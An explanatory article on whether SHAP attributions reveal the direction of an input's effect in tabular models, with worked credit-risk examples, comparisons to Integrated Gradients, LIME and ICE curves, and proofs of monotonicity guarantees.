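# Can SHAP Values Be Trusted to Show the Direction of an Input's Effect?

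## How a SHAP value is computed

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains individual predictions of a machine-learning model by splitting each one into one signed number per input. The number is positive if the input's value raised the prediction relative to the average prediction, and negative if it lowered it. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They based it on a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members.

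Many users also take the sign of a SHAP value, or the way the value changes with the input, as the direction of the input's effect on the outcome. For example, they read a positive value for missed payments as "missing payments raises the risk of default". This reading is sometimes right. To tell when, one has to know exactly how the value is computed, and for a small model the whole calculation fits on half a page.

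### Models and attributions

A tabular model makes predictions from a table in which each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is an input (often called a "feature"). During fitting, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the known outcomes. The fitted model is a fixed function f that takes a row of input values and returns one number, such as a probability of default.

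One widely used dataset covers 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, 22.1% of which defaulted. It has 23 inputs, including six months of payment history. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, fitted gradient-boosted models to this dataset and four others. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Such models predict well, but nobody can tell by looking at several hundred trees why the model gave one account a 24% chance of default and another 3%.

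An attribution is the number that an explanation method assigns to one input for one prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of a lender's model, where attributions tell an applicant how much each input influenced the decision. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) notes that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has confirmed that companies must give detailed explanations when they use machine learning to turn down a credit application.

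### Standing in for absent inputs

Crediting an input requires comparing the model's output with and without it. A fitted model can't run on an incomplete row, so SHAP replaces the missing values with values from background data, a collection of reference rows that is often a sample of the training table. A background of a single row is called a baseline. The value function, v(S), gives the model's average output when only the inputs in the set S are known.

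There are two main ways to fill in the absent inputs. Interventional (or marginal) SHAP takes their values from the background data, regardless of the values of the present inputs. Conditional (or observational) SHAP uses values that are likely given the present inputs.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form and then, to make the computation practical, approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which leads to the interventional form. The two forms agree when the inputs are independent, but they give different values when the inputs are correlated, sometimes with opposite signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the general-purpose algorithm KernelSHAP uses the interventional form by default, while TreeSHAP, the algorithm for tree models, offers an interventional version and one that estimates conditional averages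 from the splits in the trees. Two analysts can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same model and the same row.

### The Shapley formula

Suppose the inputs of a row become known one at a time, in random order. Each time an input joins, the average prediction moves a little. The SHAP value of an input is the size of its move, averaged over all possible orders. Written over sets instead of orders, with d inputs in total, the SHAP value of input i is

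φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change that input i causes when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the weight, which equals the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs. The weights sum to 1. With two inputs, there are two sets, each with weight 1/2. With three inputs, the empty set and the pair of other inputs each get 1/3, and the two sets with one member each get 1/6.

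Now a worked case. Let a lender's model predict the risk of default in per cent from m, the number of missed payments, and u, the share of the credit limit in use, from 0 to 1:

f(m, u) = 2 + 2m + 4u + 4mu

The last term is an interaction, so a missed payment adds 2 points for someone who has used none of their limit and 6 points for someone who has used all of it. The applicant has m = 3 and u = 1, so the prediction is 2 + 6 + 4 + 12 = 24. The background data have two rows, A (m = 0, u = 0) and B (m = 2, u = 1). Interventional SHAP needs the value function for four sets of inputs.

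| Known inputs | Rest filled from row A | Rest filled from row B | Average, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | f(0, 0) = 2 | f(2, 1) = 18 | 10 |
| missed payments | f(3, 0) = 8 | f(3, 1) = 24 | 16 |
| credit use | f(0, 1) = 6 | f(2, 1) = 18 | 12 |
| both | f(3, 1) = 24 | f(3, 1) = 24 | 24 |

If missed payments join first, they move the average from 10 to 16, a step of 6, and credit use then adds the remaining 8. If credit use joins first, it adds 2, and missed payments then add 12. Averaging the two orders gives

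- missed payments: (6 + 12) / 2 = 9
- credit use: (8 + 2) / 2 = 5

The two values sum to 14, which is the prediction of 24 minus the average background prediction of 10. For every model and every row, SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average background prediction. This property is called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy.

Without the interaction term 4mu, the model would be linear. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its average. The background averages are 1 missed payment and half the credit limit, so the linear part contributes 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 points for missed payments and 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 for credit use. The remaining 5 points for missed payments and 3 for credit use are their shares of the interaction. A reader can't tell from the final values of 9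 and 5 which points came from the input alone and which from the combination.

SHAP values depend just as much on the background. With row A as the only reference, the same applicant's SHAP values are 12 and 10. With row B they are 6 and 0, and the second value is 0 because the applicant and row B use the same share of their limit. The two pairs average to 9 and 5 again, because interventional SHAP is always the mean of the values that each background row would give as a baseline. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about baselines with the simplest interaction, the product of two inputs, and conclude that each set of numbers is valid for its own comparison.

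### What makes the formula special, and what it costs

Shapley's average is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) restate in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*. The values must add up to the total. Inputs that contribute identically must get identical values, and an input that contributes nothing must get zero. When two games are added together, each input's value must be the sum of its values in the separate games.

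Arguments for trusting SHAP rely heavily on this theorem, but it has two limits. First, it holds for a given value function, and Sundararajan and Najmi stress that researchers have built many value functions for the same model, each with its own "unique" answer. Second, none of the four conditions concerns how an attribution should change when the input itself increases. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of conditions. One of these, consistency, sounds closer to a guarantee about direction, but it compares two models on the same row rather than two rows under the same model.

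The computation grows quickly because d inputs form 2ᵈ sets. The 23 inputs of the Taiwanese table form about 8.4 million, and interventional SHAP needs a prediction for each set with each background row. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling sets and solving a weighted regression, so its values are estimates, and sampling error alone can give a value close to zero the wrong sign. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values in a manageable time, under whichever value function the user has picked.

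### Monotone and near-monotone models

It makes most sense to speak of "the direction" of an input's effect when the effect has only one direction. A model is monotone in an input if its output never falls (or never rises) when that input increases, whatever values the other inputs are held at. In Chen's notation, an increasing model satisfies f(xᵢ, rest) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, rest) for every c > 0 and every value of the rest. In the standard example, one more missed payment, with everything else unchanged, should never make an applicant look safer. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) gives a corporate example, in which a higher debt ratio should never lower a company's predicted risk of bankruptcy. The two-input model above is monotone in both inputs, although the interaction affects how much the output changes.

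Fitted models are often not quite monotone. Even when the true relation only rises, a finite sample contains chance dips, and a flexible model may learn them. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) simulated data from a rule that rises in two inputs, and the observed averages broke the rising pattern in 5.4% of cases for one input and 21.6% for the other. A near-monotone model is monotone except for small reversals, or except in a small share of rows. The formal measure of that share is the distance to monotonicity, which *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) defines as the smallest number of points whose outputs would have to change to make the function monotone. A model that needs changes at 10 points out of 1,000 is 1% away. The measure ignores how deep the dips are, so a model can be near-monotone in one sense but not the other.

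Developers can also prevent reversals. Common boosting libraries accept a constraint that makes the model's output only rise, or only fall, as a chosen input increases. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) applies one to the Taiwanese accounts so that the model cannot penalise people for paying early, with only a tiny effect on accuracy. Koklev measured how much such constraints lowered AUC, a score for how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, across five credit data sets. The drop was typically below 0.2% on the large data sets and around 2 to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. Any reversals the constraints removed therefore seem to have carried little useful information, at least on the large data sets.

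### The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME

Three other methods serve as points of comparison for SHAP.

The gradient is the set of local slopes. Each slope is the change in output per unit for a very small change in one input, with the others held fixed. For the applicant above, the slope in missed payments is 2 + 4u = 6 points per payment. This is a different quantity from the SHAP value of 9, and the two can differ in sign. A known weakness of the gradient is that it is zero wherever the model is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, so an input on the flat part gets no credit for the rise.

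Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the row x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t (x − x′) ) dt

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, and for the applicant with row A as baseline it gives 12 and 10, the same as SHAP. The two methods don't always agree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at the row (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley calculation gives each input 1/2.

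*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a row, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model with only a few inputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Using LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a text classifier with 94% accuracy was using words like "Posting" and "Host" to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity.

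### Reading a beeswarm plot

A SHAP value belongs to one row of data, so to view the whole model, users compute the values for many rows and usually draw them as a beeswarm plot. The developers explain the chart in *beeswarm plot*, a page of SHAP's documentation. Each input has a horizontal band, with one dot for each row of data. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the input's own value, by default from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many rows have similar SHAP values. The bands are sorted by average absolute SHAP value, with the largest at the top, and ten inputs are shown by default.

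Viewers infer the direction of an input's effect from the colours. If the red dots lie to the right and the blue dots to the left, the SHAP value rises with the input, and the viewer concludes that more of the input means a higher prediction. Here, "SHAP trend" means how an input's SHAP value changes as the input's own value changes.

The beeswarm plot for the lender's model has only three dots per input. Against the same two-row background, the SHAP values for missed payments and credit use are −4 and −4 for row A, 4 and 4 for row B, and 9 and 5 for the applicant. In the band for missed payments, the dots rise from −4 to 4 to 9 as missed payments go from 0 to 2 to 3. The band for credit use has a blue dot at −4 and two equally red dots at 4 and 5. The red dots differ, even though row B and the applicant both use their full limit, because the interaction between the inputs contributes more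 for the applicant, who has one more missed payment. Horizontal scatter among dots of the same colour often comes from such interactions.

The documentation's example is a model of who earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. From the blue dots in the band for age, the developers conclude that young people are less likely to do so. That is probably true, but they have moved from a trend in attributions to the behaviour of the model, and then to a claim about people. The last step can go badly wrong, as a plot in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows. It explains a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to US health-survey data on 25,535 people, in which age raised the predicted mortality while income, waist circumference and systolic blood pressure all lowered it. This correctly describes the model's coefficients, but it doesn't show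 that high blood pressure protects people.

Researchers often take that last step. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One of its examples is inferring from large SHAP values which customers are more likely to leave a company.

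## The sign of an attribution and the slope of the model

The *SHAP reference* in the documentation for DataRobot, a commercial modelling platform, says that SHAP values inform users "about the direction of the relationship (positive or negative)". This claim is hard to judge because people use "direction" to mean at least four things.

| Direction of | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One SHAP value (its sign) | Does this row's value of the input push the prediction above or below the background average? |
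| The SHAP trend | Do higher values of the input come with higher SHAP values? |
| The model response | If this input moved and the others stayed the same, would the output rise or fall? |
| The effect in the world | If someone really changed this input, would the outcome change, and which way? |

People affected by a model mostly want to know how its output would change if an input changed. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a loan applicant who might ask whether earning more would be enough to get the loan, and a doctor who might ask how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change the predicted outcome. If the doctor wants to know what would actually happen to the patient, answering requires causal knowledge that a fitted model may not contain.

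In the lender's model from the previous section, f(m, u) = 2 + 2m + 4u + 4mu, two of these directions are opposite. Row A has no missed payments and no credit in use, and its SHAP value for missed payments is −4. Yet one missed payment would raise its predicted risk from 2% to 4%. Both numbers are correct, because the SHAP value is negative when zero missed payments is compared with the background average of one, while the increase of 2 percentage points is the change in the prediction when missed payments go from zero to one.

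In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) describe SHAP as a height and the gradient as a local sensitivity, and they consider it ill-posed to test SHAP as if it were a gradient. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a reader who has mistaken a SHAP value for a slope.

### Linear models

The confusion is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. When input i joins a set of known inputs, its actual value takes the place of its background average x̄ᵢ, and the average prediction moves by wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ). The move is the same whichever inputs joined earlier, so averaging over all the orders changes nothing:

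φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for linear models, and for interventional SHAP it holds even when the inputs are correlated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) notes that an input's attribution in a linear model therefore does not depend on the values of the other inputs.

The sign of φᵢ depends on both the sign of the input's coefficient and whether the row's value for that input is above or below average. Suppose a lender's approval score gains 2 points for every $1,000 of savings, and the average applicant has $7,000. Applicants with $1,000, $5,000, $7,000 and $12,000 get SHAP values of −12, −4, 0 and +10 for savings, yet all four would gain 2 points from another $1,000. A positive SHAP value doesn't show the direction of the effect either, since it can come from a high value of an input that raises the score or a low value of an input that lowers it.

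When an input is skewed, most rows can have SHAP values with the opposite sign to the coefficient. If nine accounts in ten have no missed payments and the tenth has ten, the average is 1. A linear model in which every missed payment raises the risk then gives the nine below that average a negative SHAP value for missed payments.

The SHAP trend is a much better guide to direction. The four values above, plotted against savings, lie on a straight line with a slope of 2 points per $1,000, equal to the coefficient. The trend also matches the model whenever the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate curve for each input, f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Each SHAP value is then fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the background average of fᵢ, so a plot of SHAP values against the input is the model's curve for that input, shifted up or down. Günther and colleagues likewise find that in additive models this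 plot describes how the prediction changes with the input.

Enouen and Liu suggest fitting an additive model to a data set to find out whether the data are simple enough for this. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy, or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy there. Reproducing the predictions is the safer check, because two models can be equally accurate even if the black box uses interactions that the additive model lacks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* argues that even models with identical predictions on held-out data can have different attributions.

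DataRobot's sentence therefore holds for the SHAP trend, which by definition shows whether attributions rise or fall with the input. It also holds for the model response if the model is additive, and a related guarantee covers monotone models. It does not hold for the sign of a single value, even in a linear model, and nothing in the SHAP calculation justifies applying it to the effect in the world. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) makes a narrower, safer claim that SHAP values indicate the magnitude and direction of each input's contribution to a prediction. This is true of single values too, provided the reader takes "contribution" to mean a comparison with the background.

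### Changing the background

Since x̄ᵢ comes from the background data, an analyst can flip the sign of φᵢ by choosing different background data, without changing the model or the row. Suppose a lender gives applicants 0.5 points per $1,000 of income plus 2 points per $1,000 of savings, and approves those who score at least 40. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and savings of $5,000 scores 20 + 10 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan. The analyst can compare this applicant with all applicants, who average $32,000 in income and $7,000 in savings, or only with approved ones, who average $60,000 and $8,000.

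| Input | SHAP value against all applicants | SHAP value against approved applicants | Model response per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +4 | −10 | +0.5 |
| Savings | −4 | −6 | +2 |

Compared with all applicants, income seems to have helped and savings seem to be the problem, but both fall short when the comparison is with approved applicants, and income has the larger negative value. An applicant who concludes from the +4 that income needs no attention would be wrong, because earning $20,000 more would secure the loan, as would saving $5,000 more. Those amounts follow from the model response and the 10 missing points, and neither column of SHAP values contains them.

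A background of zeros is neutral in some linear models. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model in which each input adds its own value to the output. With zeros as the background, SHAP returns exactly those values. With 100 background rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the SHAP values change drastically. This follows from the formula, because the background average is now about 5 and every input below that average gets a negative attribution.

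An all-zero baseline also makes the result depend on how the analyst codes the data. Suppose a linear model predicts 3 points more for men than for women. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, a man gets +3 for gender and a woman gets 0. If the codes are swapped, the man gets 0 and the woman gets −3, although every prediction is the same. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) observes that using the mean as the baseline removes this dependence. With equal numbers of men and women, the values become +1.5 and −1.5 under either coding. However, the baseline is then a person who is half male and half female. This matters little in a linear model but requires a nonlinear model to make a prediction for a case that never occurs.

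Some analysts change the background without noticing, because software often draws a new random sample of rows for each run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP with 100 background rows on the same models and cases. For a loan that a neural network refused with high confidence, one run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, and another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. They measured the size and ranking of attributions, not their signs, and part of the variation may come from the random choice of input sets. Still, the attribution of any input whose value is close to the background average can easily change sign between samples.

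*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes Counterfactual SHAP, which uses counterfactuals as the background data. A counterfactual is a case similar to the refused applicant's that gets the other decision, so the SHAP values compare the applicant with people who got the loan. Those people all score above the cut-off and the applicant scores below it, so by completeness the applicant's SHAP values must sum to a negative number. The negative values show which inputs account for the shortfall.

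Even then, a negative value doesn't show which way to move the input. It means that, averaged over the sets, swapping in the approved applicants' values would raise the score. Those values could be higher or lower than the applicant's, for example if the model prefers loans of moderate length, so one has to check them. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* notes this problem and derives a separate trend for each input to show the direction.

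### Changing the output scale

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and convert it into a probability p with the logistic function. The conversion never changes which of two cases has the higher risk, but it can change the sign of a SHAP value. This effect is easy to calculate in a model with a single input, because the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average background prediction.

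| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Background row 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Background row 2 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Background row 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Background average | 0.333 | 0.497 |
| Row to explain | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| SHAP value | −0.233 | +0.028 |

On the log-odds scale, the one extreme background row raises the average above 0.1. The logistic function flattens near 1, so the same row raises the average much less on the probability scale, and the average stays below the prediction. The model response has the same sign on both scales because raising the log-odds also raises the probability.

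There is a second cause when a model has several inputs. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study models with two independent, normally distributed inputs whose contributions add up in log-odds. An input at its average gets a SHAP value of 0 in log-odds, but a positive value in probability if the average log-odds are positive. While the input is unknown, the possible predictions spread widely, and because the probability curve flattens as log-odds rise, high log-odds add less probability than low ones take away. Learning the input's value narrows the spread, which raises the average probability.

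Kumar and Chandran then simulated a million cases in each of several settings and counted how often the signs differed. When the contributions of the two inputs had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the log-odds and probability signs disagreed in 6.45% of cases for average log-odds of 0 and in 10.71% for average log-odds of 1. With standard deviations a hundred times smaller, the signs almost never disagreed, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over a short range. Disagreement reached about 21% when the standard deviations were a hundred times larger than the original values. They also tested a third output, the yes-or-no decision, and its signs differed from the log-odds signs in more than a fifth of cases in nearly every setting. They recommend explaining the output that the user will act on, such as the decision if the model is used to accept or reject applications.

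The output scale can also change the ranking of inputs. SHAP's documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an artificial model that adds 1 to the log-odds if input A is above 0 and 100 if input B is above 1.5. For a row where both are 0, the SHAP values are about −0.51 for A and −6 for B in log-odds, but −0.11 and −0.03 in probability. B ranks higher in log-odds because its jump of 100, though rare, is so large, but that jump can raise the probability by at most 1.

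Users may not know which scale the attributions are on. On DataRobot's platform, the explainers for tree models and deep networks give values in the units before the final conversion, while the general-purpose permutation explainer gives them in the units of the prediction. Two models of the same outcome can therefore have attributions on different scales.

### Measuring the model response directly

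Anyone who can run the model can measure how its prediction responds to an input without using SHAP. The simplest way is to compute a finite difference by changing one input in a row by a chosen step, running the model again and subtracting the original prediction from the new one. For the applicant with three missed payments and a fully used limit, one more missed payment raises the lender's model's prediction by f(4, 1) − f(3, 1) = 30 − 24 = 6 points. Testing one step for each of the 23 inputs in the Taiwanese credit table takes 23 extra predictions per account, while the exact Shapley formula involves millions of sets of inputs.

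The size of the step matters because a model made of decision trees has a staircase-shaped output. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a very small step usually produces no change. A large step can miss a dip in the output. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends finite differences over derivatives for machine-learning models, together with a measure of how far the output departs from a straight line between the two points. It also argues for dividing the data into regions and averaging the differences within each, rather than over the whole data set.

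A finite difference shows only how the prediction changes for the step tried, with the other inputs held fixed. Günther and colleagues show why the size of the step matters with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, in which a certain increase in hours worked makes the prediction favourable and a further increase makes it unfavourable again. They show why the other inputs matter with a decision tree fitted to German credit data, which rejects a loan applicant who has no savings. Raising savings to 100 Deutschmarks or more reverses the decision, but only while the applicant has no checking account.

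*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which trace the model's predictions over many values of an input instead of a single step. For each row, the procedure sets the chosen input to each value on a list, keeps the row's other inputs fixed, and plots the predictions as a line. Goldstein and colleagues use all the observed values of the input as the list, so 1,000 rows with 1,000 distinct values require a million predictions. A list of 20 values reduces that to 20,000.

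Each line shows the model's output for one row over the input's full range, including any reversals. But many points on the line combine values that may never occur together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of work experience, and the model's output there is extrapolation. Goldstein and colleagues mark each row's real value with a dot to show how far a line extends from the data. Hundreds of lines are also hard to read. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem and notes that the curves provide no single summary unless the analyst chooses and justifies one.

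Partial dependence, the usual summary of the ICE curves, is the average of all the curves at each value of the input. It needs no predictions beyond those used to draw the curves. Interventional SHAP also uses this average. If the same rows serve as background data, the partial dependence at xᵢ equals v({i}), the average prediction when only input i is known. In the lender's model, the partial dependence on missed payments rises by 4 points per payment, halfway between the increases of 2 and 6 points at the two extremes of credit use.

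Categorical inputs have no "up" or "down", so the method compares average predictions instead. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, with a model of injury severity based on 1,477 crashes of automated driving systems. They set every test case to each category in turn and averaged the predicted probabilities. They also used SHAP to explain the contributions of the values actually observed, and they treat the two methods as answers to different questions.

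Averaging hides an input's effect when the effect is positive in some rows and negative in others. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of x₂ if x₃ is at least 0 and falls by 5 otherwise. Both inputs were spread evenly between −1 and 1. They fitted a gradient-boosted model, and its partial dependence on x₂ was almost flat, as if the input didn't matter. The ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

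Applying the Shapley formula to the simulated rule itself gives x₂ a SHAP value of 2.5x₂ in the rising group and −2.5x₂ in the falling one. Within each group, the SHAP trend has the right direction but only half the true slope, because half of the weight goes to the comparison in which x₃ is unknown and the two responses cancel. In a beeswarm plot, the red dots for x₂ would lie on both sides of zero, and the viewer would need to know x₃ to explain the split.

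The same thing happened with real data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to house prices in Boston census tracts, and the partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The ICE curves stayed level up to an age of about 60, then some rose and others fell, until they differed by about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts with larger homes and fall in tracts with smaller ones.

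## What SHAP guarantees for monotone and near-monotone models

The effect in the Boston housing model had no single direction, but it does in a model that is monotone in the input, because none of the ICE curves for that input reverses direction. For such a model, SHAP values come with a guarantee about direction that can be proved in a few lines.

### Demand monotonicity and the sign guarantee

The guarantee comes from the economics of cost sharing, where several people use a common service and someone who demands more of it should not end up paying less. Sundararajan and Najmi apply the idea to attributions under the name demand monotonicity. Take any model that never falls when input i increases. An attribution method has demand monotonicity if, for every c > 0,

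φᵢ(xᵢ + c, rest) ≥ φᵢ(xᵢ, rest)

while the other inputs and the baseline stay the same. One more missed payment should never lower the attribution for missed payments.

Chen adds a weaker requirement, that the attribution never be negative when the input is at or above its baseline value.

To prove both for SHAP with a single baseline x′, consider what happens when input i joins a set S. The inputs in S already have the row's values, and the remaining inputs, R, have the baseline's values. The output moves from f(x′ᵢ, x_S, x′_R) to f(xᵢ, x_S, x′_R). Now raise xᵢ by c. The starting point of the move doesn't contain xᵢ, so it stays where it was, and the end point can't fall because the model is monotone. Every step is therefore at least as large as before, and so is their weighted average:

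φᵢ(xᵢ + c) − φᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ w(S) [ f(xᵢ + c, x_S, x′_R) − f(xᵢ, x_S, x′_R) ] ≥ 0

Here w(S) is the Shapley weight from the formula in the first section. When xᵢ equals its baseline value, every step is zero, so the attribution is zero too. The sign guarantee follows because raising xᵢ from there can't make the attribution negative, and lowering xᵢ can't make it positive.

In the lender's model, with row A (no missed payments, no credit in use) as the baseline, the applicant with three missed payments and a fully used limit has a SHAP value of 12 for missed payments. A fourth missed payment raises it to 16.

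Interventional SHAP averages these single-baseline values over the background rows. Each value rises or stays level when xᵢ increases, so the average also satisfies demand monotonicity. Against the two-row background, the applicant's value for missed payments rises from 9 to 14.

The sign guarantee is weaker here, because it applies only if xᵢ is at or above the highest background value of that input, or at or below the lowest. Being above the background average isn't enough. Suppose a model returns x² for a single non-negative input x, and the background values are 0, 0 and 9. The value x = 4 is above the background average of 3, but its SHAP value is 16 − 27 = −11, because the one large background value raises the average output to 27.

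Both proofs assume that the background stays fixed and that the software computes the values exactly. If the software draws a new background sample between two runs, the SHAP value can fall because of the sample alone. The proofs also assume interventional SHAP. Under conditional SHAP, changing xᵢ also changes the values that stand in for the absent inputs, so demand monotonicity can fail.

Even where demand monotonicity holds, it only covers changing the input in a single row, not comparing two different rows. In the lender's model, someone with four missed payments and no credit in use gets a SHAP value of 8 for missed payments, while the applicant with three missed payments and a fully used limit gets 9. So in a beeswarm plot of a monotone model, a redder dot (higher input value) can appear to the left of a bluer one (lower input value).

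The guarantee also does not extend to sums of attributions. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses a model of three inputs, σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where σ is the logistic function. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ at the row (2, 2, 2) sum to 1.33. Raising x₁ to 4 lowers the sum to 1.16, although the model's output increases with both inputs. The attribution of x₁ rises from 0.67 to 0.83, but that of x₂ drops from 0.67 to 0.33, because x₁ is now large enough to offset x₃ without x₂. If x₁ and x₂ were two measures of late payment, an analyst who added their attributions would get a smaller total for a worse record. Treating the two inputs as a single player in the Shapley calculation avoids this.

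### The consistency axiom

It is easy to confuse demand monotonicity with the consistency axiom of Lundberg and Lee, partly because of the names. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) lists consistency simply as "monotonicity", and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that an earlier work on the Shapley value, by H. P. Young, calls it strong monotonicity. The axiom concerns two value functions, v₁ and v₂, usually from two models. If, for every set S of the other inputs,

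v₁(S ∪ {i}) − v₁(S) ≥ v₂(S ∪ {i}) − v₂(S)

then input i must get at least as large an attribution under v₁ as under v₂. Suppose a second lender's model is the same as the first, except that each missed payment adds 3 points before the interaction instead of 2. Consistency then requires a larger SHAP value for the same applicant's missed payments, and the value does go up, from 9 to 11. This comparison involves no change in the applicant's record.

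Consistency can still be used to prove demand monotonicity. The proof treats the original row and the same row with input i raised as two separate games under one monotone model. With interventional SHAP, sets without i have the same value in both games, and sets with i have at least as high a value in the second. This meets the condition for consistency, so i's attribution can't fall. The argument only works if the value function is monotone too, which conditional SHAP doesn't ensure. *Explaining Risks* (2025) likewise states the sign guarantee in terms of the value function v. If adding an input never lowers v, that input's attribution can't be negative.

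Even when consistency holds, a model that responds more steeply to an input everywhere can also give that input a smaller attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the models √x + y and x + y for an x that is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The second model is steeper in x throughout that range, but at x = 2 the attribution of x is about 0.032 in the first model and 0 in the second. The steeper model has a higher output at the background value of 3, which raises the average output that a row at x = 2 is compared with.

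Consistency doesn't single out the Shapley formula unless the method must also treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundberg and Lee thought that requirement was redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, the product of three inputs that are all 1 in the row and almost always 0 in the background. A method that always adds the inputs in the same order is consistent, but unlike the Shapley value, it gives practically all the credit to the last one.

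### Where Integrated Gradients fails

Integrated Gradients has the sign guarantee. In a model that rises in xᵢ, every slope along the straight line from the baseline is at least zero, so their average is too. But it lacks demand monotonicity. Chen shows this with a function from the cost-sharing literature,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)

which is also the formula for the resistance of two resistors in parallel. It rises in both inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), where the function is 0, and x₂ held at 1, the attributions of x₁ are as follows.

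| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Integrated Gradients multiplies the distance x₁ by the average slope in x₁ along the straight line from the baseline. On the line to (1, 1), that slope is 1/4 everywhere. On the line to (3, 1), it is only 1/16, because x₁ is always three times as large as x₂. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 therefore lowers the product from 1/4 to 3/16. This can happen because raising x₁ changes the whole path from the baseline. In the Shapley calculation, x₂ stays fixed at either 0 or 1 while x₁ moves, so the move to x₁ = 3 includes the whole move to x₁ = 1, and the extra stretch can only add to the result.

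Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, under minor technical conditions, the single-baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity, linearity, symmetry, zero credit for unused inputs and invariance to units of measurement. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is Integrated Gradients. Proportionality means that attributions are proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the row (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley gives 170 and 46.

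Chen doubts that demand monotonicity is always worth having, because an attribution averages over the whole distance from the baseline, while the axiom concerns only the last increase. If the last increase is what matters, Chen suggests using the earlier row as the baseline. For a borrower whose record has worsened since last month, using last month's record as the baseline gives a non-negative attribution to every input that rose, under either method, provided the model is monotone in that input. This shows the effect of the change more directly than the difference between two attributions computed against a third row.

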